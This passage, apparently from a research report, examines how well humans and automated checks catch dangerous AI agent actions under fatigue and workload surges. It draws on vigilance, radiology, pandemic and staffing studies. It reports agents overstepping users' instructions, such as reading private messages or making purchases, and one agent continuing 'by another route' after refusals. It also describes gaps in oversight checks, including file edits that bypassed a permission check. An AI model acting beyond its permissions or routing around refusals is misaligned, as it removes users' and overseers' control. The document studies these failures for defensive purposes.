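CO-OPS did not test which of these conditions mattered. Short batches can't be the whole explanation, because detection showed no clear fall over much longer sessions. The second reader protected patients from individual mistakes but doesn't explain the lack of a clear fall, because the analysis followed each first reader's own decisions.

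Feedback has the best experimental support as a way to limit the decline in accuracy. In one experiment in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, people did a monitoring task for 18 minutes. Without feedback, their d′, a measure of how well they distinguished signals from non-signals, fell by 1.09 standard deviations between the first and last blocks. With periodic feedback, it fell by 0.40, and their threshold for reporting a signal also rose less.

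Motivation may also affect how much performance declines. *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) cites experiments in which more motivated or interested participants declined less. Mammography readers know that a missed cancer can kill someone, but people overseeing AI may find it harder to stay engaged if they doubt that their decisions make any difference.

The evidence on breaks is mixed. In *Take a break*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2023) followed 45 screeners as they read 40 three-dimensional mammograms, which took about 106 minutes on average. Those who worked without a break reported more fatigue (44%, compared with 33%), but people can feel tired without missing more cancers. Breaks are most likely to help when requests arrive too fast for reviewers to set their own pace, as with the baggage screeners.

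A security team could check for a decline by comparing the share of planted test cases its reviewers catch early and late in a session. It would need about 290 planted cases from each part to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 70%. The team should also count how often reviewers refuse harmless actions. If they refuse fewer of these and also catch fewer planted cases, that suggests their threshold for refusing an action has risen, and feedback may help more than a longer break.

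## What happens when the number of cases surges?

When requests arrive faster than a reviewer can check them, the reviewer has to either spend less time on each one or let a queue grow. Radiologists make more errors per scan on busier shifts, although other differences between shifts may partly explain this. During the COVID-19 pandemic, crowded hospitals had more deaths among some groups of patients but not others. The harm seems to have been greatest where the work was unfamiliar or couldn't wait.

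### From 60 requests an hour to 480

Suppose a reviewer gets 60 requests an hour and needs 30 seconds to check each one, which keeps them busy half the time. If the volume rises eightfold, to 480 an hour, they have 7.5 seconds for each request.

When 480 requests arrive each hour, a reviewer who insists on spending 30 seconds on each request can check only 120, so the queue grows by 360 an hour. After an eight-hour shift it holds 2,880 requests, or 24 hours of work. Even if the volume then drops back to 60 an hour, whoever is on duty can clear only 60 old requests an hour on top of the new ones, so the backlog lasts another 48 hours.

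The reviewer could instead check one request in four properly and approve the rest unread. Suppose 1% of requests are harmful and a proper check catches 90% of them. Before the surge, the reviewer misses one harmful action about every 17 hours. During the surge, the catch rate falls to 22.5% and the reviewer misses nearly four an hour. They would do better if they could tell at a glance which requests need a proper check, but the request to wipe db-04 looked just like thirty harmless ones.

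Waits become long well before the volume reaches 120 an hour. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a simple formula for one reviewer whose requests arrive at random:

average wait = average checking time × ρ / (1 − ρ)

Here ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy. The formula also assumes that checking times vary widely, as they would if most requests took seconds and a few took minutes.

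| Requests per hour | Share of time busy | Average wait before the check starts |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50% | 30 seconds |
| 96 | 80% | 2 minutes |
| 108 | 90% | 4.5 minutes |
| 114 | 95% | 9.5 minutes |
| 118 | 98% | about 30 minutes |
| 120 or more | 100% | grows without limit |

The wait climbs this steeply because requests arrive in clumps, and a reviewer can't use idle time from a quiet spell to handle later requests. When reviewers have little idle time, one clump is still waiting when the next arrives. The figures are long-run averages, which a queue close to capacity may take hours to reach, so waits early in a surge may be shorter. But an attack probably produces bigger clumps than the formula assumes, which would make the waits longer.

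The same formula shows why a reviewer would be tempted to hurry. At 114 requests an hour, cutting each check from 30 seconds to 20 reduces the average wait from nine and a half minutes to about 35 seconds. Everyone waiting for approval notices the improvement at once, but any harmful action the reviewer misses may not be discovered for days.

### The size of the autumn 2026 surge

An eightfold rise is plausible. Japan's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, received 514 reports of data breaches through unauthorised access from April to June and 830 in the first 16 days of October, according to its summary of recent breaches, *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026). The daily rate rose from fewer than six reports to about 52, roughly a ninefold increase.

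Breach reports are only a rough guide to the number of attacks. The regulator notes that a company and its contractor may both report the same incident. *Double Trouble* (2026) adds that one attack on a cloud provider can affect many of its customers. In November, for example, an attack on a single Japanese service led to breaches at about 2,200 companies, according to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). The regulator's total also leaves out sectors, such as finance and telecommunications, that report through other ministries.

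The companies that investigate attacks saw smaller and more varied increases. The table gives company figures from the Reuters survey mentioned earlier.

| Company | What it counted | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| GuidePoint Security | Calls from regular customers for response teams | Fivefold increase |
| Wiz | Requests to investigate suspected breaches | Threefold increase |
| Sygnia | Cyberattacks | Tripled from October 2025 |
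| Cisco | Incidents | More than double the 2026 average |
| Kroll | Incidents | Up 72% on October 2025 |
| Rapid7 | Incidents | Up 41%, but severe incidents level |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Incidents | Up 27% |
| Sophos | Incidents | Flat, but billable hours up 23% |
| Huntress | Incidents | Flat |

Calls and requests rose more than most of the incident counts. One likely reason is that firms at full capacity can't take on more cases, even as calls keep coming in. If so, caseloads understate the demand on defenders.

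Even a moderate rise in requests can make waits much longer. If approval requests grew in step with Kroll's incidents, a reviewer who had been busy half the time would be busy 86% of the time, and the average wait would rise from 30 seconds to about three minutes. Doubling the requests would leave the reviewer with no spare time. Nobody seems to have published how many AI actions security teams had to approve that autumn, so the increase in requests could have been larger or smaller than the rise in incidents.

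Workload also depends on how long each case takes. If requests double and each takes twice as long to check, the workload quadruples. At Sophos, the number of incidents stayed flat, but the extra hours imply that the average incident took about 23% more work.

The surge also left little time to recover. Troy Bettencourt, who leads incident response at Palo Alto Networks, told Sabin that earlier surges, such as the one after the SolarWinds attack, were different from this year's "continuous grind". His company was moving employees from other projects into incident response, which adds people but gives them unfamiliar work. The strain also reached companies that had largely escaped the attacks. The security chief of Ivanti, a software company, reported sleeping less than usual in a week when the company had little exposure to the newly found flaws. Palo Alto Networks' researchers warned that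 security teams will have to restructure to handle the load, according to *Agentic attacks, critical flaws fuel demand for incident response* (Jones, 2026).

### Errors on busy radiology shifts

Data on errors is better for radiology than for the cyberattacks, because hospitals record how many scans a doctor reads in a shift and which readings later prove wrong.

Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2024), in *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate*, studied 16 specialists who read scans of the brain, spine, head and neck at an American academic hospital. The study found 643 errors in more than 250,000 examinations from 2014 to 2020, and about 92% of the errors were rated clinically significant.

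| Examinations read in the shift | Errors per 1,000 examinations |
|---|---|
| 19 or fewer | 1.34 |
| 20 to 28 | 1.88 |
| 29 or more | 2.60 |

The error rate on the busiest shifts was almost twice the rate on the quietest, though the difference between the first two rows could be due to chance. The rate was 3.03 per 1,000 on shifts of 67 to 90 examinations and 1.34 per 1,000 on shifts of 19 or fewer, an increase of 126%. The paper's abstract gives this increase as "226% higher", but the rate was 2.26 times as high.

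A surge increases the number of errors because there are more items and each is more likely to go wrong. At these rates, a radiologist who reads 19 examinations per shift would make one detected error about every 39 shifts. One who reads 80 would make one about every four shifts, so about four times the workload leads to more than nine times as many errors per shift.

The study covers only one hospital, and its quality checks found only some of the errors. It doesn't account for shift length, which ranged from six to 12 hours, so 29 examinations could mean a hurried short shift or a fairly relaxed long one. It also doesn't adjust for how complicated the scans were. Busy shifts may have included a higher proportion of simple scans, in which case the true effect of volume would be larger than estimated. Ivanovic and colleagues cite earlier work on the same department in which experience, trainee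 involvement and emergency work did not affect errors, but this doesn't address shift length.

The researchers also used the data to set the boundaries between the groups. They tried every possible set of cut-offs and kept the one with the strongest statistical result, a method that tends to exaggerate differences. The quietest group ended at 26 examinations when they divided the shifts into two groups, at 19 with three groups and at 24 with four, so there is no good reason to think that risk jumps at the twentieth examination.

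On shifts of 91 or more examinations, the error rate was lower again, at 2.07 per 1,000. The researchers attribute this to the small number of such shifts, probably correctly. But having so few also means that the study provides little evidence about the extreme volumes that matter most in a surge.

The strong effect that another paper on the same department seems to show may be mostly an artefact. In *Impact of Shift Volume on Neuroradiology Diagnostic Errors*, Ivanovic, Paydar and colleagues (2023) found that radiologists read an average of 46.6 examinations on shifts with an error and 34.1 on shifts without one. Busy shifts contain more examinations, so they would include more of the errors even if every examination carried the same risk. Given how much shift sizes varied, equal risk would put the average for shifts with an error at roughly 45. The 2024 analysis avoids this problem by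 dividing errors by the number of examinations.

In the 2023 paper, about 84% of the errors were perceptual, meaning that the radiologist did not notice something in the image. These errors occurred on busier shifts (49.5 examinations on average) than errors of interpretation (43.3). This fits the idea that hurried people overlook things more than they misjudge them. A reviewer with 7.5 seconds might likewise not check a server's backup status, even if they know what a failed backup means.

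A lighter load might also offset some of the harm of night work. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* describes an emergency department where junior radiologists wrote about 20 reports an hour at night and 26 during the day. Senior doctors did not have to correct night reports more often than day reports. But the hospital gave the radiologists 24 hours of rest before a night shift and limited shifts to 12 hours, so the slower pace may not fully explain the result.

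### Hospitals during the pandemic

COVID-19 put many hospitals under surge load for weeks at a time. Deaths are easy to count, but they can rise in a crowded hospital even if doctors' decisions get no worse. Patients may be sicker on arrival, beds or oxygen may run short, and staff borrowed from other wards may not know the work.

Researchers can isolate the effect of crowding by studying patients who shared the same hospitals but did not have the new disease. *Outcomes Among Patients Hospitalized With Non–COVID-19 Conditions* does this for five other conditions in Alberta and Ontario, Canada, using an index of how heavy each hospital's COVID-19 caseload was. In Ontario, the average index rose from 0.12 in August 2020 to 6.03 in April 2021. Deaths within 30 days did not clearly change with the index for patients with the five conditions, but they rose with it for patients with COVID-19.

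*Intensive care unit caseload and workload and their association with outcomes* covers 415,584 admissions in Austria from 2013 to 2022. Over the whole decade, patients in units filled beyond their normal capacity were not clearly more likely to die than those in units 76–100% full, but from 2020 to 2022 they were. Deaths were also somewhat more common in units less than three-quarters full, perhaps because staff had less practice or because those units differed in other ways.

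*Association Between the COVID-19 Pandemic and Insurance-Based Disparities in Mortality* finds that during the first wave in the United States, deaths after urgent and emergency operations rose more in hospitals with many COVID-19 patients than in those with few. It does not find this pattern for planned operations.

| Patients | Comparison | Relative odds or hazard of death (95% confidence interval) |
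|---|---|---|
| Canada, five other conditions | By hospital COVID-19 caseload | No clear difference |
| Canada, COVID-19 | By hospital COVID-19 caseload | 1.80 |
| Austrian intensive care, 2013–2022 | Over 100% full against 76–100% | 1.06 (0.99–1.15) |
| Austrian intensive care, 2020–2022 | Over 100% full against 76–100% | 1.18 (1.06–1.30) |
| US planned surgery | Very high against low COVID-19 burden | 0.94 (0.66–1.33) |
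| US emergency surgery | Very high against low COVID-19 burden | 1.40 (1.24–1.59) |
| US urgent surgery | Very high against low COVID-19 burden | 1.59 (1.27–2.00) |

Some early COVID-19 patients probably died because doctors were unfamiliar with the disease. In 26 hospitals in the western United States, survival among intensive care patients rose from 60.0% to 67.6% within three months in early 2020, according to *Surge effects and survival to hospital discharge in critical care patients*. In northern Italy, deaths rose with daily admissions and the number of patients already in hospital, and fell markedly over time. *The high volume of patients admitted during the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic* suggests that deaths fell because hospitals were under less pressure and staff had gained experience. These two causes are hard to separate because the first wave came when doctors knew least about the disease.

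By the winter of 2020, hospital staff had months of experience with COVID-19, yet deaths rose again. In one large American health system, the odds of dying were 2.64 times as high for patients treated during the winter surge as for those treated just before it, and the risk returned to its earlier level afterwards (*Seasonal COVID-19 surge related hospital volumes and case fatality rates*). Inexperience can't easily explain that pattern. But patients also seemed sicker when they arrived, and statistical adjustment may not have fully accounted for this. The estimate is also imprecise, with a confidence interval from 1.46 to 5.27.

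*Increased national critical care demands were associated with a higher mortality* reports that among 8,327 patients on ventilators in Japan, deaths rose with the number of critically ill COVID-19 patients in the country but not with the number of new infections. An organisation under cyberattack should likewise pay more attention to the number of requests per reviewer than to the number of attacks in the news.

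These studies suggest that people handle a surge of familiar work better than a surge of unfamiliar work. If the same is true of AI oversight, four hundred routine password resets are less worrying than fifty requests involving a flaw discovered that week. However, deaths are an imprecise measure, because colleagues may have caught the extra mistakes in time, as in iCOMPARE. A rise in deaths could also come from a lack of equipment, which has no close equivalent when someone approves a command.

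### A thousand targets in a day

War can force a much faster pace. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, Maven, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). That averages about one target every 86 seconds.

The average applies to the whole force, so it doesn't show how long anyone spent on a target. Fifty people working in parallel could each have spent 72 minutes on every target they reviewed, while five could each have spent about seven. Planners may also have approved many of the targets before the war began. The public figures don't include the number of reviewers or the time each had.

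On that first day, missiles hit a school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, relays a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in an internal Pentagon review said that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI all contributed. *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

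The Pentagon has been slow to give its own account. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, describes an investigation that began in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike. US lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Newsweek reports that the Pentagon still had not released them by 26 November.

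If the officials' account is right, the pace may not have been the main problem. A reviewer with an hour to check the target could still approve a strike on a school if the only available image predated the school. More time would have helped only if the reviewer had used it to find newer evidence, and staffing cuts would have made that harder. To judge how much the pace mattered, we would need to know how many people checked the target, how long they took, and whether they refused other targets that day.

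## What people catch when they approve AI actions

In 2026, Anthropic inserted one clearly dangerous command into each of 1,053 coding sessions, and the people approving the agent's commands refused it only 13.6% of the time. In two smaller studies with different tasks, people stopped about 40% and 60% of the problems. None of the researchers deprived participants of sleep or simulated an emergency, and a crisis would probably lower these rates.

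### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired paid testers through a research vendor and had them use its coding agent in a test environment. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

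The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands. Allowing for chance, the true rate for people like them is probably between 12% and 16%. Anthropic ran the same commands through auto mode, the automated check described earlier, which blocked 937 of them (89%).

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Lost sleep can't easily explain a fall within one session, so habit or time on task is a likelier cause. The testers' refusal rate may also have fallen because hasty testers reached their fiftieth prompt more often than careful ones. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the position of the dangerous command.

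Even near the start of a session, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. If breaks had kept everyone at that early level, the overall catch rate would have risen only from 13.6% to about 17%. Some testers may have brought a habit of approving commands from their normal work, and a short break wouldn't undo that.

Anthropic doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands, so the fall could reflect either a weaker ability to tell harmful commands from harmless ones or a higher threshold for refusing. If testers refused 3% of harmless commands early on, for example, d′ would have started at about 0.9. If they still refused 3% after 50 prompts, d′ would have dropped to about 0.2, barely better than guessing. If they refused only 0.5%, d′ would be unchanged and only the threshold would have moved, as mostly happened with the Norwegian mammography readers.

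### Adding a person behind an automated check

It seems natural to have a person review whatever the check allows. Anthropic reports that the check blocked 800 commands that people approved, and that people refused six that the check allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
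| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People refused six of the 116 commands that the check missed, about 5%. If people and the check made their errors independently, people would have refused 13.6%, or about 16, and a shortfall this large would occur by chance less than one time in 100. However, if many testers saw the same few commands, a single deceptive command could account for much of the shortfall.

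The share of dangerous commands that get past both is

P(both miss) = P(check misses) × P(person misses, given that the check missed)

which is 0.110 × 0.948, or about 10.4%. Adding a person therefore raises the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%, instead of the 90.5% that independent errors would give. For every 1,000 dangerous commands, the person stops about six more, and has to read all the harmless commands that the check allowed as well.

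Letting people override blocked commands could do more damage. The testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that the check blocked. If they could have overridden the blocks and had made the same decisions, only 137 commands would have stayed blocked, a catch rate of 13%. People would probably take more care if they knew that a check had blocked the command, but a prompt doesn't always show this.

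*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested an arrangement like this. Participants with no professional software background supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. For one group of 44 people, an AI model allowed eight actions by itself and escalated the other ten to the participants, including all seven that overreached. People still approved those seven 46.1% of the time.

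Another 34 people decided on all 18 actions and blocked 59.6% of the overreach, compared with 53.9% for those behind the check. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the results show no sign of the improvement Turan would expect from sending people fewer requests. Eighteen requests may be too few to cause approval fatigue. The prompts also looked the same in both groups, so people behind the check had no warning that most of what they saw was overreach.

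A person helps most when they have information that the automated check lacks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) examines dangerous actions that an earlier version of the check missed. In most cases, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite the project's history, and the user would know they hadn't meant that. Anthropic's testers were not working on their own projects, so the experiment couldn't measure this advantage, and the reported six extra catches per 1,000 may be too low for someone who owns the work.

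The hospital's reviewer may not have that advantage with db-04. In the March design, the check received the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's tool output. If the agent had read a log showing the failed backup, the check wouldn't have received that log, and the reviewer's prompt leaves it out too. Both would then approve the wipe because neither had the log.

### How far the testers' results carry over

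A security analyst responsible for a hospital's servers might do better than 13.6%. The testers were not working in their own codebases and had little to lose. When a mistake would do almost no harm, the earlier formula gives a very high threshold for refusing, so a tester who noticed the danger could reasonably have approved the command anyway to get on with the task. That approval counts as a miss in the experiment, although the same person might have refused at work.

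The testers' job was also easy because the danger was visible in the command itself. Wiping db-04, by contrast, is dangerous only because of a fact that isn't on the screen. People will probably catch fewer harmful actions like this unless they already know the system well.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the results can't show how much people differ in their ability to catch them. Everyone might catch about one in seven, or one tester in seven might catch nearly all of them while the rest catch almost none. In the second case, choosing the right reviewers would matter more than giving them breaks. Planting several dangerous commands for each tester would distinguish the two cases.

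Nobody seems to have published a replication of the experiment. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, accepts that people stop paying attention to constant prompts, but notes that the check still misses 11% of the dangerous commands. Willison also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads.

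The check's 89% applies to clearly dangerous commands. In the March article, Anthropic reports that the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026) tests the check independently on deliberately ambiguous requests and finds a much higher miss rate than Anthropic's, especially because file edits could bypass the check. Anthropic has since strengthened the check, but ambiguous requests are probably common in a crisis, when people give hurried instructions.

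### Defects that passed the tests

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied how well people check an agent's finished code. Each of 36 Python programmers completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made the supplied tests fail in two, and had a silent defect that passed the tests in the other two. The instructions warned participants that passing the tests didn't guarantee correct code.

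Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five, so an organisation can't rely on reviewers to say when they are unsure. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, but some of the extra time may have gone into fixing the defect rather than finding it.

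Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners caught 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers caught 57%, though these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. If the same pattern holds for approvals, an experienced server administrator who has never used an agent may be a better reviewer than someone who uses agents heavily but knows little about servers.

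A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the previous task had failed its tests, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. This drop remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but its size is very uncertain because the 11 tasks came from only six people and some tasks were much harder than others.

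Participants caught 28% of silent defects in the first round of three tasks and 51% in the second, after they had seen how their first solutions performed. Feedback may have helped, as it did in the vigilance experiments, but practice may have helped too. In separate interviews, people said they checked less when rushed, and one associated careless use with being tired. These remarks fit the evidence on fatigue and workload but don't measure either.

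| Study | Reviewers | Problem to stop | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | A clearly dangerous command | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers | Silent defects in finished code | 39% |
| Yan, every action | 34 people without a software background | Actions beyond the user's request | 59.6% |
| Yan, behind an AI check | 44 people without a software background | Actions beyond the user's request | 53.9% |

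The table doesn't show that people without a software background make the best reviewers. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including any recipient or amount of money. Seven of the 18 actions overreached, so participants had good reason to be suspicious. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a long run of ordinary ones, and people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. The problems also varied in seriousness. In Yan's study, 88% of those who decided on every action let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many users might welcome. Excluding that action, they blocked 68% of the overreach.

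Yan's participants who decided on every action let through 94.1% of the actions the task required, so they were not simply refusing everything. Their d′ was about 1.8. They took about eight seconds per decision, roughly the time the overloaded reviewer in the earlier example had for each request. Eight seconds may be enough to judge a clearly described purchase, but it isn't enough to look up a server's backups.

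### Following the agent's lead

In flight-simulation experiments on automation bias in the early 1990s, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues found that people often missed the failures of a consistently reliable automated system when they also had to steer and manage fuel. They noticed most failures when monitoring was their only task. *From Delegation to Action Approval* notes that later research has also found that people monitor automation less closely when they are busy with other things. This is a reason to expect worse approvals from an analyst who is also answering calls about an attack.

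Recent experiments show that experts follow an AI's suggestions, but they provide less evidence about workload. The radiologists mentioned earlier became less accurate when an AI suggested the wrong reading of a mammogram. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin), which Anthropic published in October 2026, reports a trial with fifty professional analysts who specialise in estimating cause and effect. The analysts worked with a coding agent to decide whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand an advice programme.

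The analysts made four technical choices, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible options. For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent had to argue honestly and to change its view if the data clearly pointed the other way. Analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. When they later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

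Neither option was wrong, so strictly this isn't automation bias. Accepting a reasonable argument on a close call may even be sensible. The trial shows how strongly an agent can steer experts when the evidence is balanced, but not how often they would accept a harmful recommendation. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. That alone is unlikely to explain an effect this large.

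Many decisions during an attack are close calls, such as whether to isolate a server or keep watching the intruder. If security analysts behave like the people in the trial, the agent's preference would decide most of these choices, even though a person approves each one. Neither this trial nor the mammography experiment varied how busy people were, so the size of any extra effect from workload is unknown.

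### Approvals outside the laboratory

In ordinary use, people approve almost every permission prompt. The approval rate rose from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March 2026 to the 97% mentioned earlier, though habit isn't the only possible reason. The rate leaves out commands that never produce a prompt. By June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. For nearly all of them, the rule allowed either every command or a tool such as Python that can run almost anything.

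Many developers who review code carefully still approve some agent actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* surveyed 203 developers, 105 of whom said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these 105, 61% often approved at least one kind of agent action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported more approval without close review than others did for six of seven kinds of action. These figures are rough because the developers were describing their own habits, but they don't support the idea that high stakes alone make people careful.

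Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents. That adjustment may not have fully accounted for usage, though, and heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more carelessly. A warning email at the start of a crisis probably won't do much to improve approvals.

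Some of these approvals have led to damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files and finds that inadequate user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had allowed actions to run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information (some reports involved both). People write reports when something goes wrong, so a failure rate can't be calculated from these counts.

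People may already have too much to review on a normal day. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even the company's non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents produce. An organisation in this position has little spare attention for a surge when a crisis begins.

### Harm in manual and automatic sessions

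Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. An AI model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check.

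Users chose which mode to work in, so this isn't an experiment. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) quotes a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto who uses auto mode for most work but checks every action by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more serious harm simply because they contain more dangerous work.

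A hypothetical example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that, in both modes, serious harm occurs in 10% of flagged sessions that touch production systems and in 1% of the rest. If 59% of the manual sessions and 16% of the automatic ones touched production, the harm rates would be 6.3% for manual and 2.4% for automatic, even though neither mode was safer.

How Anthropic selected the sessions could also distort the comparison. If its systems flagged sessions in which the check had stopped a dangerous action, those sessions would add to the automatic total without adding any harm. But the gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested, so a difference in production work alone may not explain it. To settle the question, Anthropic would have to randomly assign similar work to the two modes.

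### Why people reject more plans than commands

Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests. One possible explanation is that most commands are safe, so even a perfect reviewer would refuse few of them. This is probably not the whole explanation, because testers in the experiment approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands. But the experiment can't show how much of the gap comes from inattention.

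Other evidence fits the earlier suggestion that people often reject a plan simply because it isn't what they wanted. In a separate usage study by Anthropic, people decided what to build and the agent decided how. Similarly, developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* gave agents less independence in planning than in any other activity, and 65% said they stepped in because an agent had misunderstood the task, compared with 34% because it was about to run a risky command.

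Plans are also easier to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that whole plans give people much more information than the single-line commands that make up most approval prompts. Yan's results fit this explanation, since people caught more when prompts described actions in plain language. But Yan's study differed from Anthropic's in too many other ways to isolate the effect of wording.

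Another explanation is repetition, since one plan can lead to dozens of commands. The fall from 17% to 5% over a session fits this, but repetition within a session can't explain why testers missed so many dangerous commands near the start. Testers may also be more reluctant to refuse a command than to reject a plan, because refusing a command interrupts work in progress. Refusing may even seem pointless, as it might have to one interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* who described refusing several requests only to see the agent continue by another route.

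The usage data can't separate these explanations, because plans and commands differ in content, clarity, number and cost. An experiment could put the same dangerous step either in a plan or in a single prompt, and vary how many requests came before it. If people caught the step more often in a plan even when it was the first request of the day, repetition could not explain the difference.

People may well examine plans more carefully, but approving a plan doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers nevertheless treated a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. Even if the agent follows the plan exactly, the plan can hide the problem. "Reinstall all compromised servers" is a sensible plan for the hospital, but a reviewer could study it carefully without learning that one of those servers has no working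 backup.

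## Staffing and rotation designs

A roster can limit how tired reviewers get, how long they sit at the screen and how many requests each handles, but it can't make them good at spotting harmful actions. All of these limits require extra people, who are scarce in a crisis.

### People needed for one seat

Filling one seat around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. If each of them spends an hour away from the screen after every two hours on it, the seat takes 6.3 people. In general,

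people per seat = 168 / (weekly hours × share of duty time at the screen × share of time not lost to leave, sickness or training)

If people are away for 15% of their working time, the figure rises from 6.3 to 7.4. The table leaves out absences so that only the pattern of breaks differs. It includes the recommendation of IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, and figures from *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026*, published by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

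| Pattern | Share of duty time at the screen | People per seat |
|---|---|---|
| No breaks | 100% | 4.2 |
| 90 minutes on, 30 off (IFATCA, for radar screens) | 75% | 5.6 |
| Two hours on, one off | 67% | 6.3 |
| 20 minutes on, 10 off (EU airport X-ray screeners) | 67% | 6.3 |
| US controllers, goal of five hours per eight-hour shift | 63% | 6.7 |
| US controllers, 2025 average of 4.01 hours | 50% | 8.4 |

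Small teams need more people per seat than the formula suggests, because they can't schedule a fraction of a person. Three people can keep two seats filled by each working two hours on and one off. A team with a single seat needs two people present at all times to allow breaks, which requires a total staff of 8.4. When not covering the seat, the second person can write up the incident or investigate requests.

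Planning assumptions can also hide a shortage. The FAA uses an "availability factor" to account for leave, training and other time controllers spend away from traffic, and for 2026 it cut this factor from 2.14 to 1.87. If staffing targets are proportional to the factor, this change alone lowered the target by about 13%, to 12,563 controllers instead of roughly 14,400. The controllers' union disputes the new model and says it wasn't involved in developing it, according to Flying magazine. A security team that assumes its reviewers will take no leave during a crisis lowers its staffing target in the same way, and will probably discover the error in the second or third week.

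Shortening shifts without adding people leads into the trap that caught the ROSTERS hospitals, where the number of patients per resident rose by 31%. With a fixed team, fewer hours each means fewer people on duty:

average number on duty = team size × weekly hours each / 168

Cutting the working week from 56 hours to 42 takes a third more people to keep each person's queue the same length, and even this may not be enough. In ROSTERS, residents' weekly hours fell by only about 10%, which explains only part of the rise in patients per resident. The rest may have come from the way the new schedule spread people over the day and night. A manager should therefore count the people on duty at each hour and not rely on the weekly total.

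### Limits on shifts, nights and rest

A cap on shift length addresses long hours awake. The evidence for capping very long shifts is fairly good. Barger and colleagues found that interns reported far more fatigue-related errors in months with shifts of 24 hours or more. The evidence is weaker for choosing between, say, ten hours and twelve. The FAA's *Chapter 2. Administration of Facilities* limits US air traffic controllers to ten "operational" hours in a shift, and any work after that must be away from live traffic. A review team could likewise let people write reports after ten hours but not approve commands.

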